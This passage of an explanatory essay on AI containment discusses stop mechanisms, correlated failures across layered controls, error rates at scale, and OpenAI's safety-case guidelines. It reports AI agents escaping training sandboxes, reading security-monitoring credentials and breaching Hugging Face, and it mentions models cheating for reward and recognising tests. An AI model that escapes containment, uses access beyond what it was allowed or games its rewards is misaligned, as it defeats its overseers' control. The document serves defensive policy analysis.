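People are also slower than agents, so Mallah wants monitoring systems to be able to stop an agent without waiting for a person. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. That should help with a failure like the one on September 20, when the automatic stop didn't work. But the 35 seconds start when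 someone gives the order, and that day the staff spent much of the delay deciding whether to give it.

### Layers that fail together

Any one control can fail, so the usual advice is to use several. Extra controls help less if they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose the benefits agency has three layers: the gateway, a network filter and a monitor. Each misses 1 harmful attempt in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

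0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three together, such as the theft of an administrator's password. That cause alone lets through 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attempts. The other misses remain independent, at 0.009 for each layer, so the total is approximately

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000. The shared cause makes the system about a thousand times worse. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures would get past that layer too. The agency would gain far more by reducing the shared portion from a tenth of the misses to a hundredth, which would bring the total down to about 1 in 10,000.

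These figures are invented, and an agency would struggle to measure its own, but it can easily check for shared administration. Three security products from three companies provide little independent protection if one login can change the settings on all of them. In July OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reduced standing privileges (access that accounts hold permanently) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

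The layers can also share an operating system, a cloud provider or a model. Mallah warns that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. An agency takes a similar risk if it uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it. Using different suppliers and administrators would help, though it costs more and gives staff more connections to configure correctly.

Even a very low error rate can be a problem for a large system. If a policy service handles 3 million requests a day and gets one in a million wrong, it makes

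3,000,000 × 0.000001 = 3

wrong decisions a day, or about 1,100 a year. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. At this volume, the top of that range would still mean 30 mistakes a day.

Some of the mistakes would be harmless refusals. But mistakes caused by a badly written rule won't occur at random. The service might mishandle every claim from people who have changed their names and get all the others right. An average error rate would hide this, so the agency needs to know which requests go wrong as well as how many.

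### What NIST, OpenAI and their critics want

NIST's position that guardrails alone aren't enough is fairly modest, because it implies that agencies need outside enforcement but not that outside enforcement is enough. Even AWS calls external controls a starting point and sells filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. AWS also expects that specialized AI agents might someday replace some of the fixed controls, which would weaken its own argument because someone might deceive those agents too.

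The best evidence for relying mainly on outside enforcement would come from tests in which it had to work without help from the model. Thakker recommends that testers assume an injection will succeed, then measure how far the hijacked agent gets, which controls hold and how long it takes anyone to notice. If independent testers did this with the most capable models and the damage stayed within what the policy allowed, the case for relying mainly on outside enforcement would be much stronger. That case would also be stronger if investigators kept tracing real incidents to missing or misconfigured boundaries instead of broken ones.

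OpenAI wants several kinds of protection together. Its proposal uses *safety cases*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* dates OpenAI's guidelines to September 29 and describes three parts:

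- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing a task by cheating, and should track whether it recognizes that it is in a test.
- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model saved during training, and do the same to every service the model could touch. This partly answers the worry that the next model will be a better attacker than the testers.
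- **Monitoring.** An automatic system should alert someone on call and pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should keep transcripts in write-once storage.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

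In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It still uses sandboxing, and now wants frontier training to run without live internet access. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model is in use. A government customer gets the model at that later stage, so the agency's own gateway has to provide much of the containment.

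Some evidence suggests that the combination works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight in the replay, so September 20 is a better test. Containment failed that day, but the monitoring caught the breach quickly, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

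OpenAI's approach would have more support if there were more cases in which one layer failed and another prevented the harm. Developers should test all their layers against the same attempts and publish how many get past every layer, because separate success rates can't reveal a shared weakness. Ideally, someone else would check the results. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommended validated safety cases and noted that independent evaluators had done little to verify developers' detection methods.

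Some critics doubt that any set of safeguards will keep up, and want limits on which models companies build or release. Somani and colleagues don't go that far, but warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He thinks OpenAI's safety-case plan would be a great improvement if fully carried out, though perhaps still not enough. He also suggests that Anthropic hold back its next large models until about the end of the year unless a competitor catches up.

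OpenAI accepts limits in some circumstances. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training after its incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do.

However, limiting only deployment would not have prevented the worst cases of 2026, because the Hugging Face and September 20 incidents both happened during testing or training. That would have required limits on what OpenAI trained or how it tested its models. Such limits could also delay useful products, and a company that accepts them alone may fall behind its competitors.

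The benefits agency can limit capability on a small scale without waiting for Congress. Summarizing medical evidence doesn't require a model that is good at breaking into software, so the agency could choose a weaker model that does the job well.

The critics' case would be stronger if new models kept escaping from environments that developers had already tested and strengthened, and weaker if escapes became rarer as models became more capable. A count of incidents can't settle this, because it also rises when companies look harder or disclose more. The Mitiga executive says in TechRadar that the true number for 2026 is probably more than 80, well above what the companies disclosed. A rate would be more useful, but companies would need to publish how many runs they checked, as Anthropic did for its review in July. If every developer published similar figures for each new model, they would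 show whether containment was keeping up as models became more capable.
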